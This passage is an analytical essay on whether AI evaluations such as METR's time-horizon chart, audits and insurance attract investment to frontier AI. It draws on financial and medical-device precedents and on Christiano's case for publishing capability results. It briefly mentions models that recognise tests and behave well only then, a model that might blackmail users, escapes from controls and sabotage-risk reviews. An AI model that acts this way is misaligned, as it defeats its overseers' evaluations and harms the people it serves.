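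Grady and Huang read the chart fairly cautiously. They assume that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes at the start of 2026, which is closer to METR's 80% figure at the time than to its 50% figure of about five hours. Getting from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months at their pace. At the faster pace that METR reported later that month, agents would reach a full day's work in about 17 months, in mid-2027.

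Wall Street investors also study the chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote in April 2026, in an article that ran in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?* He compared the chart with the slides that the analyst Mary Meeker showed during the internet boom, which moved markets. He also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of continuing the trend.

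By the time of Roose's article, people already joked about the chart's importance to share prices. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* reports that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described it as "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". The essay also cites Rogé Karma's article in *The Atlantic*, which treats the chart as evidence that AI is not a bubble. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have endlessly reposted screenshots of the chart. He thinks its tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased.

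METR released a heavily redacted study of Anthropic in November 2026, the month of the company's share offering. According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company. It set off fears of runaway self-improvement, but investors could also have taken it as a sign that Anthropic was about to pull ahead.

METR's staff describe their purpose without mentioning investors. In 2024 its co-founder Beth Barnes told the podcaster Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". She said that METR mostly tested capabilities because the case that current models were safe rested on what they could not do, and that tests of control or of models' aims might matter more later. Other staff told Roose that they choose the questions most valuable to the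 world to answer and do not root for any particular result. These statements are a good reply to anyone who suspects METR of promoting the industry, but they don't answer *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, which concerns the chart's effects rather than METR's motives.

### Model reports as advertising

Some critics make a related complaint about the reports that developers publish on their own models, which they read as advertisements aimed at customers and investors. A new model costs billions of dollars and may attract billions more. The critics argue that a company with so much at stake will choose which tests to run and which figures to put first, though they do not claim that the contents are false.

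Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos show how much the choice of figure can matter. The model had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack and succeeded 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for its predecessor. But Anthropic had removed important defences from the test version of the browser, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that the real browser no longer contains. Without those bugs, the success rate was 4.4%. Anthropic published both numbers, but investors who hear only the 72% figure will think the model far more capable than if they had heard both.

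Reports of bad behaviour, such as a model escaping its controls, can also make the model sound powerful. Gebru and Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, that the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were security failures, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They also say the mathematical breakthroughs that companies announced that summer were less original than they looked.

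Some disclosures, however, seem like poor marketing, such as telling business customers that the product might blackmail them. Developers have also admitted mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered, such as accidentally training a model on its private reasoning in a way that makes that reasoning less trustworthy. Advertising explains the choice of headline figures much better than it explains these admissions. A report can serve as both advertising and disclosure, so an investor has to judge each result separately.

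### Did the chart move any money?

Grady and Huang's Sequoia essay shows that investors cite the chart, but not that the chart changed an investment. The essay reports no investments and mostly advises founders on what to build. A firm that has already decided to back AI needs evidence to put in its essays, and METR's curve is easy to cite. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* infers from Sequoia's fame, and from venture capitalists' tendency to follow each other, that the chart has probably drawn in venture funding. That is plausible, but a record of a fund increasing its offer after a METR result would be much better evidence.

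Sequoia had other ways to learn that agents were improving. Grady and Huang's first example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which they had seen cross a threshold in the previous few weeks, and they list products that already do work in law, medicine and recruitment. They also thank Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, for reviewing a draft. Investors could watch sales too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion about three months later, while the longest horizon on METR's chart roughly doubled. Revenue was probably more persuasive than the chart, because investors' returns depend on it.

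The chart is most useful for forecasting. Someone financing a data centre opening in 2028 wants to know what models will be able to do by then, and this year's sales are a poor guide. If the chart has attracted extra investment, it has probably done so by making investors more confident that progress will continue.

That confidence would be poorly supported. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours did not, so Fithian's finding does not explain the recent growth. Investors should be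 more troubled by Marcus's argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain probably came from added tools, such as programs that run and check code. The chart therefore does not prove that another trillion dollars would continue the trend.

The chart also cannot have started the race, because METR published it in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT set off the boom. Two months before publication, OpenAI and its partners had said that they intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. The horizon had already been doubling every seven months for six years, and any acceleration since 2024 also began before the chart came out. Much of the spending came later, and the chart may have influenced that.

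Some defenders of the chart reject the comparison with Moore's law altogether. They say that AI improves regardless of what anyone believes, because it follows scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data that go into it. This is a poor reply, because how much computing power people buy depends on what they believe.

The chart encouraged investors because AI improved faster than most people expected. If progress had been slow, an honest measure could have discouraged them. Even METR's own staff were surprised by the pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. METR has also published discouraging results. In its 2025 randomised trial, software developers thought AI tools made them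 about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. Sceptics used the result as proof that the coding boom was hype. METR later estimated that the tools were by then saving developers about 20% of their time.

More realistic tests may now restrain investors' enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's original tasks, the best models had a 50% chance of completing work that would take a person 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time. He finds that the lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal results and 41 times those in Google's. If investors are putting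 money into AI because they misread the chart, better tests should reduce investment. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so investors who read the results correctly could still find plenty of reason to invest.

### Why the argument does not cover every safety test

METR's chart measures only what models can do, so investors can treat a longer time horizon as a forecast of sales. Behaviour and safeguard evaluations provide no such forecast. They could still attract investment by reassuring investors about safety, but the evidence about the chart does not show that they do, because none of the chart's documented users was looking for that reassurance.

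*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* makes a similar distinction. It exempts most of METR's other work, including tests of how easily people can monitor what a model is doing, because such tests imply that developers should make their models easier to monitor. The comparison with Moore's law supports this kind of testing, because developers would spend more on oversight if they competed for the best monitoring score as they do for the longest time horizon. They might also cheat by training models to behave well whenever they recognise a test, and some of the most powerful models can already recognise tests.

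## The view that assurance should attract capital

Safety tests could bring money into frontier AI by reassuring investors, even if the tests promise no new sales, and many advocates of stricter testing hope they will. These advocates want assurance, which means well-founded confidence that a developer's safety claims are true. If customers, insurers and investors will pay for assurance, a developer has a commercial reason to accept independent checks even where no law requires them. Critics of testing see any extra money this brings in as a drawback, but advocates welcome it, mainly because they expect it to go to safer companies.

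### What investors could gain from an audit

Brundage and colleagues want audits partly to make AI safer and partly to let people invest in it and use it with more confidence. They think frontier AI is unusually hard to invest in responsibly because several problems make each other worse. Nobody can fully predict how the systems will behave, liability law is still changing, and a developer knows far more about its models than any outsider.

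Much of the benefit would reach investors through the developer's customers. A hospital that wants to use a model today has to judge its safety largely alone, and few hospitals employ anyone who can. One good audit could serve every hospital, bank and government department. Brundage and colleagues expect adoption to spread beyond the few firms with real technical expertise, which would give the developer a larger market.

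An audit could also reduce legal uncertainty. After an accident, a court may have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and nobody yet knows what standard courts will apply to frontier AI. A company that relied on a recognised independent assessment before deploying a model could show the assessment to the court, so its investors would have less reason to fear a finding of negligence.

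Some insurers refuse to cover any harm from AI because the risks are new, hard to measure and potentially catastrophic. Audits would give them comparable data on each developer. Brundage and colleagues expect this to make insurance available and so lower developers' cost of capital. Audits would also help businesses that build products on another developer's model, since their insurers cannot otherwise assess its risks.

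These are predictions because, according to the paper, the kind of auditing it describes did not yet exist when it came out in January 2026. The predictions do have some precedents. Aviation leaders supported the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. Makers of consumer goods pay Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, to certify their products when shoppers avoid uncertified ones.

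A careful company also benefits when its rivals are careful. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set back the whole American nuclear industry, and a 2008 contaminated-milk scandal in China made people distrust other dairies for years. An investor in the safest AI developer could therefore lose money from a disaster at the least safe one, and would gain if auditors prevented it.

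Some of the people who argue that assurance should attract capital would profit if it did. The paper's contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification. Two work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI products. Contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they do not prove the argument wrong.

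### Putting a price on risk

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue more broadly for using markets to govern AI. They discuss insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks before a deal (due diligence), each of which could make a risky developer pay more for something it needs. They regard uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to business use of AI, and note that some suppliers have offered customers unlimited compensation for damage to keep up sales.

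They describe an investor's decision with a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

The standard deviation measures the investor's uncertainty, and λ measures how much she dislikes it. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has an expected return of $11 billion with a standard deviation of $6 billion. An investor whose λ is 0.25 values it at $9.5 billion and does not invest. If an audit halves the standard deviation without changing the expected return, she values the project at $10.25 billion and invests.

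Under the same formula, an audit may add little during a boom. Tomei and colleagues think λ falls when investors are excited about AI. With a λ of 0.1, the investor values the unaudited project at $10.4 billion, so she would fund it without an audit. Audits should therefore attract the most new money when investors are nervous, for example after an accident or a fall in share prices.

The formula also leaves out external harm, unless the company has to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. They also do not expect every market check to increase investment. They think insurers' sober estimates of risk could restrain hype, as they have in property markets exposed to climate damage.

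### Why insurance might keep audits honest

A developer that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient auditor, but an insurer that relies on the audit has a reason to want it to be accurate. The insurer will pay more claims than it planned for if it underestimates the risk, and will charge too much and lose customers to a rival if it overestimates it.

*Underwriting Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay by AIUC's founders, Kvist, Dattani and Wang, argues that insurance, standards and audits reinforce one another. A standard lists the protections a company should have, an auditor checks whether it has them, and an insurer charges less if it does. After an accident, the insurer learns which protections failed and has a financial reason to get the standard changed. The founders present this as a way to make AI safer while speeding up its adoption.

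Suppose an AI product has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. An insurer has to charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected claims, plus its own costs. If an audit shows that better safeguards have halved the chance, the insurer can charge $500,000 less. The company then has a reason to pay for the safeguards and the audit even if its shareholders never read the result.

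This has precedents too. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer buildings. Tomei and colleagues describe how commercial property owners facing higher premiums recently installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better terms. Cyber insurers charge less to companies with good security and turn away those whose security is too weak.

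Insurance can also make a company careless, since the insurer will pay for part of the damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers try to prevent this by making safety standards a condition of cover, monitoring their customers and refusing some claims. These methods work only if insurers can tell a safe customer from a dangerous one, and they have little experience with frontier AI to base that judgment on.

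AIUC sells the arrangement that its founders recommend. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million in its first funding round and written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which draws on the EU's AI Act and American government guidance. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Dattani was METR's chief operating officer before joining its board. They know the field well, but their company will earn more if businesses believe AI needs certificates and insurance.

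Insurers have the least financial incentive to study the largest disasters. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to study what would push the damage past $50 million. A government could require developers to buy cover for catastrophes, but it would have to stop them from using a captive, an insurer the developer owns, because a captive puts no independent party's money at risk.

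### Moving capital towards safer developers

The strongest argument for assurance is that it would help careful developers compete for capital. Brundage and colleagues fear that a market without audits will lead to adverse selection, in which worse sellers drive out better ones. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one without spending the money to back them up. Investors who cannot tell the two apart offer both the same terms, so the careless company has more to spend on growth. An audit that exposed the difference would let the careful company raise money on better terms.

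Suppose two developers have $50 billion each. The careful one causes 10 cents of external harm for every dollar it spends, and the careless one causes 30 cents, so together they cause $20 billion of harm. After an audit, investors move $20 billion from the careless developer to the careful one, and the harm falls to $16 billion. If the audit also draws new investors into the industry and all of them choose the careful developer, they can invest $40 billion before the harm returns to $20 billion.

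The result is much worse if both developers pass the audit. Investors then have more confidence in the industry but no reason to prefer the careful company. If they give each developer another $20 billion, the harm rises from $20 billion to $28 billion. Real harm will not grow in exact proportion to spending, but the example shows that the selective case depends heavily on audits that reveal differences between companies.

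Some advocates of assurance also want every developer to take part, which can make it harder for investors to tell companies apart. Brundage and colleagues favour wide participation because they worry that careful companies will bear the cost of audits while careless ones avoid them. A compulsory audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2027, solves that problem. But if every developer receives the same certificate, investors learn only that the whole industry meets the minimum. Audits will move money between companies only if auditors publish findings detailed enough to show which ones exceed it.

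A poor audit result would restrain some developers more than others. It might lead investors to put less money into a careless start-up without slowing a careless cloud company that can pay for its models out of its own profits.

### Compulsory disclosure and share prices

A 1964 American law provides good evidence that investors value disclosure. Companies listed on stock exchanges had faced mandatory disclosure rules since 1934, but companies whose shares traded "over the counter", directly between dealers, had not. The law extended the rules to large over-the-counter companies.

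Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used the 1964 law to measure what disclosure was worth to shareholders. In the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, shares in the companies the law affected most rose about 3.5% more than general market movements would explain. Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, these shares outperformed those of listed companies of similar size and valuation, which already disclosed, by between 11.5% and 22.1%.

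A company whose share price rises 3.5% can raise the same sum by selling about 3% fewer new shares. The study therefore supports the theory that disclosure can lower the cost of capital, though it does not show that the companies then invested more.

Greenstone and colleagues suggest that shareholders gained because the new rules led managers to focus more on shareholders' interests, but they cannot tell how much of that gain came at other people's expense. Financial disclosure protects the investors who read it. An AI safety audit that mainly protected the public would give shareholders less reason to bid up the share price, and managers who focused more on shareholders' interests might even spend less on protecting the public.

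### Approval rules for medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison because makers of risky new devices must satisfy a safety regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling them in the United States. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined how long approval took for high-risk devices. The sample covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays* (2015). The first company in a category waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the second, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimated that tying up capital for the extra months cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new device to market.

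Stern tested whether pioneers wait longer because the FDA has to understand a new technology. The test covered devices such as implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. The FDA approved the first one in 1984, and from 1997 it put some later models in new product categories because their design had changed. According to the earlier version of the study in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (Stern, 2014), the first company in each new category still faced a delay, although the FDA already knew the technology well.

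Much of the delay seems to have come from doubt about what an application should contain. When the FDA published objective guidelines for a category, later applicants were approved faster. This supports the advocates of AI standards, because it suggests a regulator can make testing cheaper by explaining in advance what counts as a pass. Investors could also predict more easily how long a test would take.

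Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they had less money to cover the delay. Frontier developers are always pioneers in some sense, since each new model can do things that no auditor has tested. Strict tests with unclear rules could therefore favour the richest developers, even if they are not the safest.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, asked whether testing medical devices is worthwhile. They compared the markets for stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, in the United States and the European Union, which required less testing. Testing gave doctors more information about a new stent's quality, but made the stent more expensive to launch and delayed its arrival. Using a market model to add up the gains and losses to buyers and sellers, they found that the American rules were about as good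 as possible, while the EU would have gained from more testing. In a summary for LSE Business Review, they warned against drawing broad policy conclusions from stents.

Less regulation can also encourage innovation. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Companies, especially small ones and those with little experience of regulation, then produced more and better new technology in the deregulated types. More companies entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Rates of serious injury and death did not rise measurably. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because deregulation exposed them to more lawsuits.

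The two results are compatible because Grennan and Town studied new products that doctors knew little about, while Rogers studied types of device that had been in use for years. Testing raises buyers' confidence most when they have few other ways to judge quality. Frontier models resemble new stents in this respect, because a developer can replace its best model within months, before customers have much experience with it. Lawsuits may have kept the deregulated devices safe, but they would work less well for AI harms that victims cannot trace to a particular model.

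### Does drug approval create a market?

In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company promised £100 to anyone who used its inhaler as directed for two weeks and still caught influenza. A Mrs Carlill did so, caught influenza and won the money in court. The company then doubled the reward and extended it to 18 more ailments. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, uses the story to illustrate the drug market before regulators checked the products. Most medicines did not work, and the few companies with a useful one had trouble distinguishing themselves.

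Critics of drug approval usually say that it discourages research. Since 1962, the FDA has approved drugs only if they are proven both safe and effective, which takes long and costly trials. Several studies attributed a fall in the number of new drugs to the 1962 rules. The wait for approval also uses up part of the 20-year patent that lets the inventor charge a high price. Katz cites an estimate that companies wait an average of eight years for approval after receiving a patent.

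Katz argues that these critics consider only the costs of FDA approval. Approval also certifies that a drug works, and buyers will pay more for a drug they can trust. Private substitutes such as brands and guarantees may not provide the same confidence. If certification raises the price of good drugs enough, it may encourage research overall. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter similarly argues that approval rules help create the confidence that a drug market depends on.

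Katz did not measure the effect and described the article mainly as an agenda for future research. The argument also depends on a regulator that rejects bad drugs. Nobody in the United States has that power over frontier AI, so a developer may be free to release a model whatever an audit finds. A certificate adds less value when models can be released without one.

### The ratings that misled investors

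Before 2008, investors in American mortgages relied on independent assurance, and it failed them. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold the rights to the borrowers' payments in layers. The bottom layers took the first losses, so the top layers looked very safe, and rating agencies gave many of them the highest grade, AAA. Pension funds and foreign banks could then buy them without examining the loans. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, the agency Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded.

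The agencies' worst technical mistake was to underestimate how many loans could fail together. Suppose a top layer loses money only if three loans all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000. If all three loans fail together whenever house prices fall across the country, it is 1 in 10. An agency that estimated each loan's risk correctly but assumed the failures were unrelated would therefore underestimate the layer's risk by a factor of 100.

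Something similar could happen with AI. Tomei and colleagues warn that many industries build on the same few models, so one flaw could cause failures in all of them. An auditor or insurer who examined each company's product separately might find a small risk in each and miss the large risk they share.

The agencies also had an incentive to rate generously, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could choose which agency to hire. Financial auditors have had the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors would depend on a few clients from the start, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

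Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an official body to supervise the auditors. They consider it urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

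The mortgage case supports half of the argument for assurance. The ratings attracted capital, probably more than any AI audit has so far. But much of that capital went to reckless lenders, because the ratings hid the differences between good loans and bad ones. When investors lost faith in the ratings, they also stopped buying sound securities.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

All of these industries had more settled tests than frontier AI has. A listed company reports its profits under accounting rules that let investors compare it with other companies, and a device maker may have published guidelines to follow. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that AI evaluators usually work under confidential contracts with terms specific to each developer. Most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and they tested systems once, although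 developers changed those systems often. An investor cannot safely compare two developers if their evaluators looked at different things.

Failures also came to light fairly quickly in the older industries. Doctors noticed when a stent failed, and borrowers began to default on bad mortgages within a few years. Investors could then tell which certificates had been worthless. They get no such feedback about the risk of a rare AI catastrophe. Suppose an auditor puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1% when it is really 1%. There is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, in which case the auditor will look reliable throughout.

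Frontier AI also differs in who is harmed. A faulty device harms patients, who can sue the manufacturer, and a misleading prospectus harms investors who bought the shares. Patients and investors have a reason to demand better information and often the means to punish a company that misleads them. By contrast, someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help was probably never the developer's customer.

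The comparison works better for ordinary failures of AI products. If an AI agent permanently deletes a customer's files, the customer notices, complains and may leave. A developer that can prove its agents rarely do this can use the proof to win customers, which its investors should welcome. Audits are therefore more likely to attract capital by showing that a product is reliable than by showing that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although many of the people who want audits are worried about catastrophe.

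### Confidence that outruns the tests

The main objection to relying on assurance is that it may make investors more confident than the tests justify. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap could be wider for AI audits, because investors have more trouble understanding what the auditor did.

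Suppose an investor thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer is honest about its safety work. An honest developer always passes an audit. A dishonest one has a 90% chance of passing a superficial audit that relies on the company's own statements, but only a 20% chance of passing a deep one. After a pass, the investor should raise her estimate to about 82% if the audit was superficial and to about 95% if it was deep. If she hears only that the company passed an audit, she may raise her estimate to 95% even though the audit was superficial and justifies only 82%.

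Brundage and colleagues designed their four levels of assurance partly to prevent this mistake. Each audit report would state its level, what the auditor examined and what they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first and lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A second-level auditor would see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at risk across the whole company. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples of the lowest level.

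The levels also let people ask for as much assurance as they need. An investor choosing between two developers may need only a quick check, while a government checking whether a company has kept a promise may have to rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues think a single kind of audit would be too weak for some purposes or too burdensome for others. They also want every conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since a change to the model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

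Investors could still misread assurance levels. A level describes how thoroughly the auditor examined the developer, not how safe the developer is, so a company audited at a high level could still have alarming results. Investors used to credit ratings may assume that a higher level means a safer company. Mortgage securities also had finely graded ratings, and investors who trusted those ratings lost money.

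A careful investor can use the grades to judge roughly how much confidence is reasonable now. Current audits reach only the first level, so a pass should raise her confidence only a little and should not lead her to accept a much lower return.

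## The view that the benefits outweigh the extra speed

Someone who believes that test results draw money into frontier AI, and wishes they didn't, can still want testers to publish them. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), took this position in July 2023, arguing that sharing information about what models can do reduces the risk from AI even though it may increase investment. His essay remains the fullest direct comparison of the two effects, and he gave rough estimates of both.

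### A decision about what to publish

In 2023, ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), was testing agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Such an agent combines a language model with scaffolding, a program that lets the model plan, use tools and see the results of its actions. Complete records of the tests would help outsiders judge the models, but they might also help programmers build better agents.

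ARC Evals knew of one case where its work had inspired a programmer. Toran Bruce Richards created Auto-GPT, a program that sets a language model to pursue a goal by itself, after reading about ARC Evals' tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* says someone would probably have built a similar program soon anyway, since the makers of LangChain, a tool for building agents, had started independently.

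ARC Evals asked Christiano to explain his view publicly while it decided what to release. Its staff mostly agreed with him, though less confidently, and guessed that publishing more would reduce risk. But some people who reviewed a draft of the report had serious concerns, so in August 2023 the team removed the full transcripts and the detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It offered to consider safety researchers' requests for more information. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is a later version of the report.

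Christiano co-wrote that report and helped start the team, so he had a stake in the work he was defending. He anticipated the suspicion of bias and replied that he had supported the project because he already thought its benefits easily outweighed its downsides.

The team also set a standard for such decisions. According to ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the team would impose risks on society only if they were small compared with those that AI developers impose and came with proportionate benefits. The committee could not overrule the team but could criticise it publicly. METR later became more open and released test tasks, software and instructions in its *Autonomy evals guide*.

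### What better information could prevent

Christiano's argument covers test results, the tasks and methods behind them, and discussions of what models do well or badly. It also covers small improvements in agent design that testers cannot easily separate from their results.

He expects developers to take too few precautions if they underestimate their own models. For example, a company deciding how much to spend on security has to estimate what a thief could do with its model. Even a cautious company may trust the results of a test that its model detected, if it assumes the model cannot tell a test from real use.

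The information is most useful before a company has spent its money. METR's Beth Barnes made this point in *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an interview recorded in February 2025. She wants developers to test their best existing model, and check which protections will be ready in time, before they pay to train the next one. Once the new model is trained, they will find it hard not to use something so expensive, and a thief or a careless employee could do harm with it even before its release.

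Christiano also expects evidence of dangerous capabilities to be one of the main things that leads governments to act, unless a serious accident happens first. He thinks clear evidence matters more for policy than for investment, because officials wait for experts to agree, while enthusiastic investors do not. Such evidence also makes reckless plans harder to defend among researchers.

He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, but he had no way to measure the improvement or its effect. He expected the benefit to be largest over the following few years, while AI could still take people by surprise, and to shrink as dangerous capabilities became obvious.

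### Why he expects little extra speed

Christiano accepts that test results can speed up AI development in two ways. Investors who had underestimated the models may spend more, and researchers who learn where the models fail may fix the faults sooner. He thinks most of the effect comes through investment, because developers had recently made progress mainly by building larger and more efficient models, which did not require knowing the models' weaknesses in detail.

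He then gives two reasons to think the effect on investment is modest. In 2023, keen investors and developers were already pushing so hard that they were short of chips and trained staff, so another keen investor would add less to the pace than earlier ones had. Developers also used the models every day, so they would learn less from a published result than an official who had never used a model.

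Useful ideas also tend to occur to several people at once. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A tester who had kept quiet about the technique would have delayed its spread very little.

Christiano also complains that people blame far too many things for the speed of AI progress. If every product launch, research paper and new recruit sped up AI as much as worried observers think, their effects would add up to much more than 100% of the progress.

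His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing capability information are 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. If publication averts 10 units of harm, the extra speed causes 1 to 2. An error of a factor of four in either estimate alone would not change the conclusion, but smaller errors in both could. If the benefit is half what he thought and the harm from acceleration is three times as large, publication averts 5 units of harm and causes 3 to 6, so it might do more harm than good. Errors of that size are easy to imagine, since he had no data for either number.

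### A day now for half a day later

Christiano considers the downside of extra speed so small partly because he thinks faster progress today can mean slower progress later. He made this argument about agents. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and he worried that they might be investing only millions in agents. If so, many cheap improvements to agents remained. Developers who left these until models were much more powerful could make them all at once, and AI would suddenly become far more capable. Making them early would use them up while models were still weak.

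Suppose better agents bring AI forward by one day now. Some of the improvements behind that gain would otherwise have come later, so later progress is slower. Christiano guesses that this slowdown gives back half a day. Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner, but people have lost a day while AI is weak and gained half a day while it is strong.

He values a day in the later period at about twice a day now. By then researchers will be able to study dangerous behaviour in real systems, many more of them will be working on it, and governments will be paying attention. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then

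net cost = 1 − r × v

With his figures, the net loss is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 days, so the extra speed does no net harm. But he considers any value of r from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. If no time is regained, the net loss is 1 − 0 × 2 = 1 day. If 0.9 days are regained, it is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 days, so the speed-up is worth as much as 0.8 extra days now.

The table shows the net loss, in days at today's value, for different views of how much a later day is worth. A negative number is a benefit.

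| Days returned later | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

If none of the lost time is regained later, the value of the later days makes no difference. Christiano's range for r therefore includes both serious harm and a large benefit. Given that range, he tentatively guessed that better agents were good for safety overall, but strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up for that reason.

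An r of zero also does not apply to all spending on AI. Christiano notes that r must average zero across every kind of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Neglected fields have a positive r because they still have easy improvements to use up, while heavily funded fields tend to have a negative r. He thinks r is positive for software and well below zero for more or better chips. If r were −0.5, the loss from a day gained now would be 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 days.

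Buying chips that already exist is a partial exception. A company that buys up the available supply can train a bigger model next year, but must then wait for manufacturers to make more chips. Christiano thought in 2023 that more investment in AI generally was probably harmful, though much less so than many people feared.

### Whether early investment builds momentum

Other people expect a speed-up now to cause more speed-up later. Engineers who build today's agents will be quicker to build better ones when a stronger model arrives, and a product that sells well pays for the next one. In Christiano's formula, this momentum makes r negative even for agents, so a day gained now leads to a total speed-up of more than a day.

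Christiano answered that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported the opposite conclusion, although he admitted the question was not simple. He said he had not seen anyone properly set out the case for momentum.

Commercial results since then support that case more than he allowed. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in early 2026 as its coding agent spread, and it will spend much of the money it raised in November on computing power for later models. If Anthropic had sold agents a year earlier, it would probably have raised large sums earlier too.

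Growth like this must slow eventually, as METR's David Rein suggested in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). He sees the rise in time horizons as something like an economic trend, the result of companies competing with growing budgets, and said it could break if the economy cannot pay for ever larger data centres. Early investment could thus produce momentum for some years and a slowdown afterwards. The slowdown would help only if it came before AI was too dangerous to control, and Christiano assumes in his half-day estimate that it will.

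### Habryka's objection about agents

Christiano also considered agents an unusually safe kind of AI, which gave him another reason not to fear faster progress in them. An agent like Auto-GPT works in steps that a person can read and judge. If more of an agent's ability comes from its scaffolding, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which is less likely to be able to deceive them.

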